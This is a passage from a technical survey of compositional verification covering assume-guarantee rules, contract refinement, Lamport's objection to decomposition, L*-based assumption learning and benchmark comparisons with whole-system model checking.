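Checking that a component works in every environment, with no assumption, is also hard in general, because an environment can block different choices at different moments. In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001) prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so some instances require exponential time. But for several common kinds of property, including those about all paths, they show that existing model checkers already give correct answers or need only slight changes.

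These results all concern the worst case, and many assumptions used in practice are short. Still, they suggest keeping assumptions short and simple, because a large component with a short assumption may be feasible to verify when a small component with a long, intricate one is not.

No proof rule can make all composed systems easy to verify. Rohloff and Lafortune show in *On the Computational Complexity of the Verification of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* that several problems of comparing sets of interacting automata are PSPACE-complete, even when every state is an acceptable place to stop. Checking a composition of many components against a safety property is a problem of this kind. If every correct system had a chain of assumptions only polynomially larger than its components, one could guess the assumptions and check each link quickly. The problem would then be in NP, the class of problems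 whose solutions are quick to verify, and NP would equal PSPACE. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, in which case some correct systems have no small assumptions of this form.

### Compatibility, refinement and substitution

A contract can also save work when engineers assemble a system or replace part of it. Benveniste and colleagues define a contract as a set of correct implementations together with a set of legal environments. A contract is consistent if it has at least one implementation, and compatible if it has at least one legal environment. Their theory doesn't specify how to write these sets down, so it covers many earlier theories.

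Two components are compatible if at least one environment lets them work together, even if others would make them fail. Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues (2002), in *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces*, treat this as a game. One player chooses the external inputs and tries to keep both components' assumptions true, while the other chooses the components' outputs and tries to violate those assumptions. The components are compatible if the first player has a winning strategy, and the least restrictive winning strategy becomes the assumption of the combined system.

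One example connects an adder to a counter that counts down 3, 2, 1, 0 and controls what the adder does. The adder assumes that the counter never shows 0. A reset signal sends the counter back to 3, but takes effect one step late. The reset therefore has to be active when the counter shows 1, and the outside world must prepare it while the counter shows 2. The combination has an assumption about when to reset that neither component's contract contained.

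Refinement is the condition for replacing one component with another. Many older theories required the replacement's behaviour to be a subset of the original's, for inputs as well as outputs. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that this is wrong for inputs, because a replacement that accepts fewer inputs can cause a deadlock in a system where the original worked. Under their definition, as in interface automata, the replacement must accept at least the original's inputs and produce no new outputs in response to them. A component that meets this condition fits into every design that accommodated the original.

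In *Interface-based design*, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2005) name two benefits of such theories. Incremental design means engineers can check whether some components fit together before they know the interfaces of the rest. Independent implementability means separate teams can refine compatible interfaces without talking to each other, and the results will remain compatible. For a skill library, this justifies the zero in the table's last row.

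The compatibility check itself can still take a lot of computation. Chakrabarti and colleagues implemented their method in the model checker Mocha. The largest interfaces they could check were about the same size as the largest models Mocha could verify for safety, so any saving again depends on small interfaces. Resources shared by all components are also awkward to handle. Benveniste and colleagues describe their contracts for scheduling as subtle because time and computing resources have "a strong global flavor". The charge level of a shared battery is global in the same way.

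### Lamport's objection

Leslie Lamport proved one of the best-known circular rules with Abadi, but two years after it was published he argued that such theorems are rarely worth using. In *Composition* (Lamport 1998), first presented at a 1997 symposium, he argues that breaking a system into processes and reasoning about each separately usually adds work.

Lamport's argument starts from the fact that every mathematical proof already breaks a large claim into smaller ones. A direct proof about a system with several processes shows that each kind of step the system can take is allowed. A proof by components considers the same steps but groups them by process. In the best case, Lamport says, this means carrying out exactly the steps of the direct proof. It also requires inventing an assumption for each component and checking the theorem's premises, and liveness may cause further trouble.

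In a comment on *Composition*, Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time. Nobody designs such an algorithm by writing the processes separately and then combining them. The natural way to prove it correct is to find an invariant, a statement about the whole system that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

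Lamport also proposes two empirical laws. The length of a proof is proportional to the length of the detailed specification times the length of the invariant, and the length of the invariant is proportional to that of the specification. Proof length therefore grows with the square of specification length. Lamport compares a 50-line specification of a textbook-style algorithm with a 1,900-line specification of a protocol for a new computer. The second is 38 times as long, and Lamport expects its proof to be about 1,500 times as long. A clever abstraction might shorten a proof by a factor of five, but the growth would still be quadratic.

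Later data fit the general shape of this law. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues found a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the data covered 15,018 lemmas from a public archive of proofs and from the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel. The study measured individual lemmas, not whole systems, and did not compare proofs with and without decomposition, so it supports quadratic growth but not Lamport's conclusion about components. The microkerneldude blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) uses the result to argue that ratios of proof size to code size are meaningless for comparing projects. Extrapolating from small verified systems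 to large ones calls for similar caution.

Under the quadratic law, decomposition shortens the total proof only if the parts need shorter invariants than the whole system does. If the 1,900-line specification is cut into 38 parts of 50 lines each, and each part needs an invariant in proportion to its own length, the total proof shrinks by a factor of 38. If each part needs an invariant as long as the whole system's, the total stays the same. The saving therefore depends on whether a short assumption can stand in for the other 37 parts. Lamport would presumably reply that a direct proof can use the same short facts without any theorem about components. That seems right for a person proving one fixed system correct, but it leaves open whether thinking in components helps people find those facts.

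Lamport allows two exceptions. In one, decomposition is worth the extra work because it makes the components small enough for a model checker, which then does most of the proof. His example is his earlier work with Kurshan on verifying a 64-bit multiplier. This exception covers much of the field, including the rover study and most of the algorithms that find assumptions.

The other exception is a component that people may use in several systems. Lamport says compositional reasoning "cannot be avoided" in this case, since there is no single complete system to reason about. But Lamport thought the subject was unlikely to become a practical concern within 15 years. Engineers in 1997 rarely wrote formal specifications at all, and it seemed naive to expect extra proofs from them in case someone reused a component later.

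### How far reuse covers skill libraries

A skill library fits the second exception closely, because people build it to be reused. The doubt about engineers' motivation is also weaker here, because they know that every task that involves picking something up will call a grasping skill.

The exception shows that contracts are necessary for a verdict that covers future combinations, but not that they take little computation to prove. Whether they save computation depends on how many different sequences the robot will actually run, which may be far fewer than 312,500,000. Suppose proving one skill's contract takes as much computation as verifying one whole sequence, and pair checks take none. Proving fifty contracts then takes as much computation as verifying 50 different sequences, so contracts save computation only beyond that number. With 1,024 variants per skill, the threshold rises to 51,200.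 Verifying a factory robot's thirty fixed routines one at a time might therefore take less computation, even if the contracts are simple. A household robot that puts together a new sequence for each request could pass either threshold, and it also needs a verdict before it starts moving.

Some library properties also resemble mutual exclusion. If two robots share a doorway, no handover condition between one robot's consecutive skills will keep both robots from entering at once. Someone has to find an invariant that covers both robots and write each skill's contract so that the skill preserves it. A new skill needs only a proof that it preserves the invariant, so the library still benefits from reuse. But a new robot that follows different rules at the doorway may require a different invariant and new proofs for every skill that relied on the old one.

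Lamport's exception also assumes a written specification, which a trained policy lacks. The policy's guarantee may also hold only with some probability. The comparison should include the work of finding the policy's start condition, which the counts of proofs and pairs omit.

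## How assumptions are learned automatically

If the components are finite-state models, a program can find the assumption. The three-step construction of the weakest assumption does this, but it produces nothing until it finishes, and it may run out of memory first. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) describes a method that works towards the weakest assumption gradually. The L* learning algorithm proposes a small assumption, a model checker tests it, and each failed test leads to a more detailed proposal. If memory runs out, the latest proposal still gives engineers a rough idea of what the component needs.

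### The L* algorithm

L* works out an exact finite automaton from the answers to a series of questions, without using neural networks. Dana Angluin published it in 1987, and Cobleigh and colleagues use an improved version that Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire published in 1993.

L* learns an unknown set U of action sequences over a finite alphabet Σ. It works only if some deterministic finite automaton recognises U. Such an automaton reads a sequence one action at a time, moves to exactly one next state on each action, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state.

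L* needs a teacher to answer two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether a given sequence is in U. The second, a conjecture, is whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the sequences in U. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly.

Two sequences can lead to the same state if, whatever actions we add to both, either both results are in U or neither is. L* can't try every such continuation, so it keeps a list of the ones that have told sequences apart so far. Its observation table has a row for each sequence and a column for each continuation, and each cell records whether the row's sequence followed by the column's continuation is in U.

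The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Start with the empty sequence as the only state row and the empty continuation as the only column. Add a row for each single action.
2. Fill the empty cells with membership queries.
3. Check whether the table is closed, meaning that every other row has the same answers as some state row. If a row matches none of them, it stands for a new state. Make it a state row, add a row for each way of extending it by one action, and return to step 2.
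4. Build a conjecture. Each state row becomes a state, which accepts if the row's own sequence is in U. The arrow for action a from row s leads to the state row whose answers match those for s followed by a.
5. If the teacher supplies a counterexample, find a continuation inside it that exposes the mistake, add that continuation as a column, and return to step 2.

The last step splits the counterexample in two at different points. At each split, L* replaces the first part with the row for the state the conjecture has reached by then, and queries the result. Splitting before the first action gives the correct answer for the counterexample, and splitting after the last gives the conjecture's wrong answer. The answer must therefore change somewhere in between, and a binary search finds a point where it does. The actions after that point form the new column.

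In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) wrote Angluin's original version in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. They proved that it terminates and returns the smallest automaton for U if the teacher's answers are all correct. They also proved that if the teacher may accept a wrong conjecture but never gives a false counterexample, learning still terminates and returns an automaton no larger than the smallest one for U.

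### A model checker as the teacher

In Cobleigh and colleagues' framework, U is the weakest assumption under which component M1 satisfies property P. Its alphabet Σ contains the actions of M1 or P that are also actions of the other component, M2.

To answer a membership query about a sequence t, the framework builds a small transition system that can perform t and nothing else. It then checks the triple ⟨t⟩M1⟨P⟩. If M1 cannot violate P in that environment, t belongs to the weakest assumption. Because P is a safety property, if a sequence lets M1 violate it, so does every longer sequence that begins with that sequence. The framework can therefore answer queries about these longer sequences without running the model checker.

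Each conjectured assumption A must satisfy both premises of the basic rule. The framework first checks ⟨A⟩M1⟨P⟩. If this check fails, A is too weak because it permits behavior that lets M1 violate P. The framework then restricts the model checker's counterexample to the actions in Σ and returns it to L* as a sequence that the next assumption must exclude.

If the check on M1 succeeds, the framework checks ⟨true⟩M2⟨A⟩. If that check also succeeds, the proof is complete. If it fails, M2 can perform some sequence t that A forbids, and the framework uses one more membership query to check whether M1 can violate P while its environment performs t. If M1 can, then M1 and M2 can violate P together, and the framework reports the combined run as an error. If M1 cannot, the counterexample is spurious because A is stricter than it needs to be, and the framework returns t to L* as a sequence to allow.

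The teacher accepts any assumption that passes both checks, even if it is not the weakest one. Like Mascherbauer and Aichernig's less reliable teacher, it gives only genuine counterexamples, but its acceptance doesn't show that the automaton is exactly right. The proof is still valid because it depends on the basic rule, not on L* having found U. The framework also always reaches a verdict. If L* reaches the weakest assumption, the check on M1 succeeds by definition, and any sequence of M2 that the assumption forbids is a real violation.

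Cobleigh and colleagues found a violation in the plan-execution software of NASA's K9 rover. One component was not supposed to read a shared variable after a second component had read it but before the second had cleared it. The first three learned assumptions, with one, two and three states, were too weak. The fourth had five states and passed the check on the first component, but the second component could violate it. Replaying the violating sequence of actions on the first component led to the error state, so the design was faulty.

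Păsăreanu and colleagues extend the framework to more components by applying it repeatedly. The assumption learned for M1 becomes the property that M2 must satisfy, given a new assumption about M3 and the rest, and so on down the chain. They also automate the symmetric rule, with a separate copy of L* for each component. When that rule's final premise fails, they replay the counterexample on every component. The counterexample is a real violation only if every component can take part in it. Otherwise, the framework weakens the assumptions of those that cannot.

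### Learning the channel's assumption

The channel example shows the whole procedure. M1 is Input, M2 is Output, and P is Order, the property that inputs and outputs alternate. Σ contains send, output and ack, but not input, because Output doesn't take part in that action.

L* begins with the empty sequence and the three single actions. The empty sequence and send are harmless. An ack is harmless too, because it cannot happen before Input has sent anything. But output can happen before any input, which violates Order. The row for output matches no state row, so it becomes a second state. All its extensions also violate Order, which closes the table.

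The first conjecture therefore has one ordinary state, which permits send and ack at any time, and an error state for output. The check on Input fails with the run input, send, ack, input, which is send, ack once the inputs are removed. The conjecture uses the same state at the start and after a send, but an ack is harmless at the start and dangerous after a send. L* adds ack as a column, and the row for send now differs from the row for the empty sequence, so it becomes a third state. After a few more queries the table is closed again.

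| Sequence | Allowed? | Allowed if ack follows? | Meaning in the new conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | state 0 |
| send | yes | no | state 1 |
| output | no | no | error state |
| ack | yes | yes | from state 0, ack leads to 0 |
| send, output | yes | yes | from state 1, output leads to 0 |
| send, send | yes | yes | from state 1, send leads to 0 |
| send, ack | no | no | from state 1, ack leads to error |

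The table leaves out three sequences that begin with output, for which every answer is no. Deleting the error state gives exactly the assumption A proposed earlier. A passes both checks, so the run ends after two conjectures.

With Output′, the run is the same up to this point. Then the check on the second component fails on the sequence send, send, output, and a membership query shows that this counterexample is spurious. L* adds output as a column. The new table separates the start, where an output is dangerous, from situations that Input can never reach, where any action is harmless. The assumption therefore gains a third ordinary state, which permits every action from then on.

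This third conjecture is too weak because it still treats the situation after send, output like the start. At the start, Input cannot take part in an ack, so the conjecture permits anything after one. After send, output, however, an ack is a normal step that completes the cycle, and an output straight after it would violate Order. Adding one more column separates the two situations. The fourth conjecture has four ordinary states, passes both checks and is the weakest assumption.

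### How many queries it takes

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the weakest assumption, including the error state. Let |Σ| be the number of interface actions and m the length of the longest counterexample. L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures, since each conjecture has more states than the one before and none has more than n. It makes O(|Σ|n² + n log m) membership queries.

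Most queries fill the table. It has at most n state rows, at most |Σ|n rows that extend them, and at most n columns, which gives the first term. The binary search takes about log m queries for each counterexample, which gives the second term. The run with Output′ had |Σ| = 3 and n = 5, and made three wrong conjectures out of a possible four.

The internal states of M1 do not appear in the bound, but they affect how long each query takes and can make n very large, as in the button example. Each extra action in the interface adds rows to the table. It may also increase n, because the assumption may have to distinguish situations that would otherwise look the same. Since the table grows with the square of n, this indirect effect can be larger than the direct one.

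### Starting with a smaller interface

Many interface actions are irrelevant to a given property. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a server that lends a resource to two clients. Each client can request the resource, be granted or denied it, and cancel when finished, so the two clients have eight interface actions. The property is that only one client holds the resource at a time. Using all eight actions, L* learns an assumption about the server with eight states. Using only the four grant and cancel actions, it learns an assumption with three states. Counting the error state, |Σ|n² falls from 648 to 64.

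Alphabet refinement searches for such a reduced alphabet automatically. It first runs L* with only the interface actions that the property mentions. A proof from this run is valid, but a violation may come from the missing actions.

Suppose the starting alphabet leaves out client 2's cancel action. The server can lend the resource to client 2, take it back, and lend it to client 1. With that action hidden, this looks like two grants in a row, which would violate the property. The framework therefore repeats the check with all eight actions visible. This check shows no violation by the clients, so the counterexample is spurious.

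To decide which actions to add, the framework compares the server's actual run with the imagined run in which the clients violate the property: both clients request the resource, then client 2 receives a grant, then client 1 does. Păsăreanu and colleagues try three ways of comparing them. Adding every action that occurs in only one of the runs adds client 2's cancel, which is the missing action. Scanning from the beginning for the first difference adds the two requests, and scanning from the end adds only client 1's request. Both scans miss the cancel, so they need at least one more round. On longer runs, however, adding every difference may bring in many actions that the proof doesn't need.

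Each round adds at least one action, so there are never more rounds than interface actions. In the worst case, the method repeats the learning several times and still ends up with the full interface. *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Abd Elkader, 2016) describes an alternative by Sagar Chaki and Ofer Strichman, which collects all the spurious counterexamples found so far and computes a smallest alphabet that rules them all out.

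### Assumptions between two limits

L* gets its membership answers from M1 and P, and uses M2 only to test conjectures. It can therefore learn details that don't matter for the system being verified. For Output′ it learned an assumption with four states, but two are enough. In the original assumption A, a second send leads from state 1 back to state 0. If it stays in state 1 instead, Output′ satisfies the assumption, and Input still meets Order because it never sends twice in a row.

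Chen, Farzan and colleagues, in *Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification*, search directly for the smallest assumption. An assumption works if it permits every sequence M2 can perform and forbids every sequence that would let M1 violate P. Their observation table marks the first kind "yes", the second "no", and all others "don't care", because the assumption may either permit or forbid them. A sequence that qualifies as both "yes" and "no" is a real violation. The algorithm then looks for the smallest automaton that agrees with every "yes" and "no".

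Chen and colleagues bound the number of membership queries by roughly (mn)², where m and n are the sizes of the smallest automata for M2's behaviour and for the dangerous sequences. They also show that an earlier algorithm with the same goal, by Gupta, McMillan and Fu, can need exponentially many queries. But using the "don't care" entries to find the smallest automaton takes a lot of computation, so for verification Chen and colleagues use a faster version that usually finds a small assumption but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

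In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou instead build the assumption from M2. They begin by merging all of M2's states into one, which permits every interface action at any time. Merging states can only add behaviour, so M2 always satisfies the assumption and only the check on M1 remains. If that check fails, the algorithm replays the counterexample on M2. If M2 can perform it, the violation is real. If not, the algorithm splits a merged state so that the assumption no longer allows the counterexample.

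Bobaru and colleagues try this on a channel whose Output accepts repeated sends. The one-state assumption fails because it permits an output at the start, which the real component cannot do. A single refinement separates the state in which an output is possible from the two in which it is not, giving the two-state assumption described above. The algorithm needs at most as many refinements as M2 has states, because in the worst case it undoes all the merging and recovers M2 itself. The assumptions can also be nondeterministic, so they are sometimes exponentially smaller than anything L* could produce.

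These methods search for an assumption that suits one particular M2, which does not always suit a library of reusable skills. A small assumption tailored to one gripper may exclude other grippers that would have worked. Cobleigh and colleagues suggest learning the weakest assumption before any partner exists, by replacing the check on M2 with a set of test sequences designed to expose any difference between the conjecture and the weakest assumption. This takes longer but would reject fewer acceptable partners later.

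### Learning formulas instead of states

L* builds its assumptions one state at a time, so it is a poor fit for symbolic model checkers, which handle huge sets of states as single formulas. He, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Symbolic Assume-Guarantee Reasoning through BDD Learning*, learn the formulas directly. They describe a component by a set of true/false variables and two formulas, one for its possible initial states and one for its possible steps. A separate learner works on each formula, using membership queries to check whether the real environment could start in a given state or move from one state to another. If the learners find no simpler assumption, they eventually reproduce the environment's own formulas.

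The learners represent formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one variable at a time and merge tests with identical outcomes. For a formula with m variables whose diagram has n nodes, a learner needs at most n conjectures and about 2n(log₂ m + 3n) membership queries. Thirty variables describe about a billion states, but a simple rule about them may fit in a few dozen nodes. The learned assumption uses the same variables as the environment, so it has just as many possible states, but it is easier to check because its formula is simpler.

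Other researchers had already learned Boolean formulas to represent assumptions, using model checkers that report one erroneous run at a time. He and colleagues use checkers that report a set of runs. Their algorithm gives the learners one spurious run from the set, then checks whether the revised assumption still permits any of the others. It calls the model checker again only when the assumption excludes every run in the set.

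### Two assumptions at once

A circular rule needs two assumptions that fit each other. Abd Elkader automates the search for a rule with three premises, where g1 describes M1 and g2 describes M2:

> 1. Whenever a run of M1 satisfies g2 up to step k − 1, it satisfies g1 up to step k.
> 2. The same holds for M2, with g1 and g2 exchanged.
> 3. g1 and g2 together imply P.

A failed check does not show which assumption is at fault. Suppose M1 can perform a sequence σ and then an action a. If g2 permits σ but g1 forbids σ followed by a, the first premise fails. We could make it hold by changing g1 to permit the longer sequence or by changing g2 to forbid σ. L* cannot record such a choice, because each cell of its table holds a definite answer about one assumption.

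Abd Elkader's algorithm records the choice as a constraint, "g1 permits σ followed by a, or g2 forbids σ", and adds it to those from earlier rounds. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a logical formula, then searches for two transition systems that meet all the constraints. The algorithm limits their combined number of states and raises the limit only when no pair within it meets the constraints. Every pair of assumptions that would complete the proof satisfies all the constraints, so the first pair to pass the three premises has the fewest total states of any such pair.

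Abd Elkader tries this on a modified channel in which each component, alone, could do things that the other prevents. In the seventh round, the algorithm finds two assumptions with two states each, whereas L* needs three states for the basic rule's single assumption. That assumption has to permit everything Output could do in any environment, while g2 in the circular rule only has to cover what Output does alongside Input.

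### What the algorithms need

All these algorithms need a finite interface listed in advance. L* gives every action its own rows in the table, and Mascherbauer and Aichernig's program takes the alphabet as an explicit list. This is awkward for components that exchange numbers or text. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) handles such data by treating each program statement, such as an assignment or a comparison, as one letter of a finite alphabet. Even then, the weakest assumption may have no finite automaton. The method still always finishes if the property holds. If the property fails, the method tries to repair the program. In one example, a component doubles a password as a toy form of encryption, and the result can be too large to store. The repair makes the other component send only passwords below 2^63.

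Algorithms that learn assumptions also need a formal model to query. A component may respond to the same sequence in different ways, depending on hidden internal steps. A model checker covers all of these responses, while running a trained grasping policy once shows only one. One option is to learn a model of the component first. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that automata learning can approximate a black-box system with a surrogate model that tools can analyse. But without an existing model, the only way to test a conjectured automaton is to try sequences on the component. Mascherbauer and Aichernig demonstrate their program with a teacher that tries random sequences. This teacher never gives a false counterexample, but it may accept a wrong automaton, and a proof based on that automaton may not hold for the real component.

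Learning is even harder if nobody knows how the system divides into components. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) uses one learner per component, and every learner gets its answers from the system as a whole. For a particular component, an answer may therefore be unknown or a counterexample may be misleading. But every counterexample is valid for at least one learner, so some learner can always make progress.

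Finally, learning automates the search for the assumption, but someone still has to write the property P. The answer to every query depends on P, so the learned assumption covers only what the component needs to satisfy P. For example, an assumption under which a carrying skill never drops a cup may still allow surroundings in which it spills the coffee. To rule out spills as well, someone has to define a spill precisely and run the learning again.

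## Benchmark comparisons with whole-system checking

Assume-guarantee reasoning was hard to test fairly when someone had to write an assumption by hand for every system, property and way of dividing the system. Once learning algorithms could find the assumptions, researchers could time the method against whole-system checking on the same models. The results are mixed and depend heavily on how one divides the system.

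### Every way of splitting a system in two

In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every way of dividing each of a set of systems into two groups of modules. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and learned assumptions automatically with a method Cobleigh had helped to invent. They then enlarged each system by adding copies of its repeated tasks, to see whether the divided proof could handle sizes that whole-system checking could not. It could in only a few cases, and then only for systems a few sizes larger. They call the results discouraging.

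Trying every split favors assume-guarantee reasoning, since an engineer with a new system does not know which split is best. One of the systems was Chiron, a graphical user interface in which several "artists" draw in response to events. The version with two artists has eight modules, and there are 127 ways to divide them into two groups. Each additional artist roughly doubles that number.

Simple arithmetic suggests why the gain in size was small. Suppose a system with n identical tasks has about bⁿ states. However we split it in two, one half contains at least n/2 of the tasks and may have about b^(n/2) states. A checker that can handle a whole system of ten tasks could then handle at most about twenty tasks when the system is split, even if finding the assumption takes no effort. Handling more tasks would require more parts, or some way of shrinking each half before checking it.

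### Learning with smaller interfaces

Păsăreanu and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that learned assumptions can make verification "significantly more scalable". They also used LTSA, but added alphabet refinement, which starts with a few interface actions and adds others only when needed. They split each system into all its modules and learned an assumption for one module at a time. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and one gigabyte of memory.

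The models included Chiron and a self-service gas station, as well as the part of the flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers in which an arbiter allocates resources among several users. The rover property is that driving and communicating never happen at the same time. The table gives results for the largest versions and for the next-smaller rover model.

| Model | Whole-system check | Learning with alphabet refinement | Largest assumption reached |
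|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 0.8 s | 47 s | 25 states |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 1.2 s | 6.6 s | 4 states |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | 1.5 s | over 30 min | 76 states |
| Rover, 5 users | 28 s | 35 s | 12 states |
| Rover, 6 users | out of memory | 92 s | 14 states |

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran sixteen such comparisons, counting the smaller versions. Learning was faster in only one, the rover with six users. It used less memory in seven and ran out of time in three, all on the second Chiron property.

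The evidence for the method is how running time grows as users are added. Going from four rover users to five multiplied the time for whole-system checking by 19 and the time for learning by less than three. With six users, whole-system checking ran out of memory after ten minutes, while learning took 2.6 times as long as with five. If this pattern continued, the gap would widen with every added user. But six users was the largest version tested, and on the other models learning did not go from being slower than whole-system checking to being faster.

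Most of these results depended on alphabet refinement, without which learning one module at a time finished in only one of the sixteen cases. In another experiment, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the rover model with three users into two groups. Without refinement, the learner ran out of time with an assumption of 377 states and no verdict. With refinement, the largest assumption had 8 states and the proof took 12 seconds.

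### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions make them appear. On the rover model, learning handled one size larger than whole-system checking could, which is consistent with Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke's "a few sizes larger". On the gas station and Chiron, which both studies used, Păsăreanu and colleagues found no size at which learning succeeded and whole-system checking failed.

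Păsăreanu and colleagues had also chosen hard properties for the gas station and Chiron models. An earlier version of the all-splits study covered four gas station properties and nine Chiron properties. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, learning outperformed whole-system checking on most of these and needed only one-state assumptions. They took their test cases from the rest, where assumptions had grown large. The method can therefore do better on an average property than their slow times on these models suggest.

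Learning won on most properties, yet the study's conclusion was discouraging, probably because the wins measure performance at a given size and the conclusion concerns how large a system can be checked. If each added task multiplies the number of states by ten, a proof that needs a tenth of the memory is a clear win at any given size, but it lets the checker handle only one more task.

The choice of split can matter more than any of this. With four rover users, learning took 14 seconds one module at a time, but 20 minutes when half of the users formed one component and the rest of the system formed the other. For the second Chiron property, splitting the system into two groups worked better. With five artists, that split took 18 seconds and needed an assumption of only three states, while learning one module at a time timed out. Whole-system checking was faster than either split in both cases,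 at about 1.5 seconds.

The reported times may also omit some of the work of finding good splits. Păsăreanu and colleagues generated all possible orders of the modules in advance and picked the one with the smallest interfaces. When there were too many orders to list, they reused one that had worked on a smaller version. For the two-way splits of the gas station and Chiron, they extended the best splits the all-splits study found at the smallest size.

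### Letting a program choose the split

Nam and Alur (2006), in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, automate the division of a system into parts. They treat the system as a set of true/false variables, each with an update rule. For each variable, they draw one link joining it to all the variables whose rules read it. A standard partitioning program then divides the variables into groups of similar size while cutting as few links as possible, so the groups exchange few variables. Both their learner and NuSMV, the whole-system checker they compare it with, are symbolic.

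Their tool was faster than NuSMV on ten of fourteen test cases. On four of those ten, NuSMV had not finished after two hours, while their tool took between 0.7 and 32 seconds. NuSMV was faster on the other four. On two versions of an arbiter circuit called syncarb, it took a tenth of a second, while their tool took more than five minutes. On two versions of a model called barrel, NuSMV took 20 and 81 minutes, and their tool timed out.

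Nam and Alur attribute the failures to the size of the assumptions. In most successful cases, every part needed an assumption of only two states, but when syncarb was split in two, each assumption had 131. The theory predicts exactly these conditions, but they are hard to recognise in advance. The number of parts has no consistent effect, as the times for four of their models show.

| Model | Whole system | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts |
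|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple4 | over 2 h | 1,526 s | 1.8 s | 0.7 s |
| guidance2 | over 2 h | 1,680 s | 34 s | 6.6 s |
| robot1 | 654 s | 283 s | over 2 h | over 2 h |
| syncarb4 | 0.1 s | 332 s | 643 s | 4,520 s |

The comparison with NuSMV uses the best number of parts for each model, and leaves out the time spent trying the others. It is flattering in other ways too. Four of the ten wins are on artificial models that Nam and Alur knew to have small assumptions. Two properties of the guidance model do not appear in it at all, and the new tool had failed to settle either within two hours using two parts. An earlier tool, with splits chosen by hand, had settled them in about two and six minutes. The automatic splits had fewer interface variables than the manual ones in both cases, so a narrow interface did not guarantee an easy proof. (The new tool also used a different proof rule, which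 may be part of the reason.)

In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2009) refine the partitioning by using a data-mining algorithm to find variables that often occur together in the update rules. They give the links between these variables more weight, so the partitioning program tends to keep the variables in the same part. They compared this method with Nam and Alur's unweighted method and with whole-system checking on eight models, each divided into two parts.

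Each way of splitting the system was faster than whole-system checking on seven of the eight models. The unweighted split was slower on peterson, a small mutual-exclusion model, and the weighted split was slower on guidance. On peterson, whole-system checking took 28 seconds, the weighted split 0.65 seconds and the unweighted split 114 seconds. Both splits had seven interface variables, and the difference in time came entirely from which variables were grouped together. On guidance, the unweighted split took 4 seconds, the weighted split 20 and whole-system checking 19. Zhu and colleagues suspect that most variables in guidance interact with too few others for the data mining to find useful patterns.

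NuSMV's whole-system check of Nam and Alur's versions of syncarb finished almost instantly. Zhu and colleagues used a larger version and different tools. Their whole-system check had not finished after 20 minutes, while their check of the split system took 76 seconds. A large speed-up may therefore reflect a whole-system checker that is poorly suited to the model, so a careful comparison would try several checkers.

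### Recomposition and distributed protocols

A finer split is not always better, and recombining some parts can help. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) presents Recomp-Verify, a tool based on this idea for specifications in TLA+, Lamport's language for describing concurrent systems. The tool first cuts a specification into the smallest pieces it can, ideally with one variable each, then combines some of them into larger components before checking.

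Recomp-Verify does not learn assumptions. It uses a close relative of assume-guarantee reasoning called compositional reachability analysis:

1. Build the states of the component that contains the variables in the property, and merge states that behave identically from outside.
2. If no error state is reachable, stop, because adding further components can only remove behaviour.
3. Otherwise, build and merge the states of the next component, compose it with the result so far, and return to step 2.

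The components combined so far describe the environment more exactly with each round. The method saves the most when it can stop early, without analyzing the rest of the system.

The main example is two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Each database has a resource manager, and a central transaction manager tells all of them to commit only if every one has reported that it is ready. The property to verify is that no two resource managers disagree about the outcome. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, lists the system's states one by one and needed nearly ten minutes and more than 10 million states to check nine resource managers. With ten, it had not finished after an hour and 48 million states.

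Dardik and colleagues divide the specification into four components: the resource managers, the messages in the network, and two halves of the transaction manager. With ten resource managers, checking these took 92 seconds and, by their account of the example, at most 261,002 states. Their benchmark table gives a peak of 482,577 states for what appears to be the same split, which is still only about one per cent of the number TLC had listed. Combining the messages with one half of the transaction manager cut the time to 51 seconds. Most of the saving comes from merging states. In the 51-second version, merging reduces the resource managers, combined with the property, from 477,454 states to 13,291.

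The full benchmark has 33 entries, mostly distributed protocols, each with a ten-minute limit. When Dardik and colleagues chose the combinations by hand and gave each tool one processor thread, Recomp-Verify completed 29 entries by their count, and TLC completed 24. Each tool was faster on 14 entries, and they tied on 5.

In a second comparison, each tool had four threads, and Recomp-Verify chose its own combinations by running four strategies in parallel and taking the first to finish. It completed 32 entries, while TLC still completed 24. One of the four strategies was to run TLC on the undivided system, and this finished first in 18 of the 32 entries. Splitting the system finished first in the other 14, including eight that TLC could not complete within the limit with four threads, so splitting accounts for the whole difference between the two totals.

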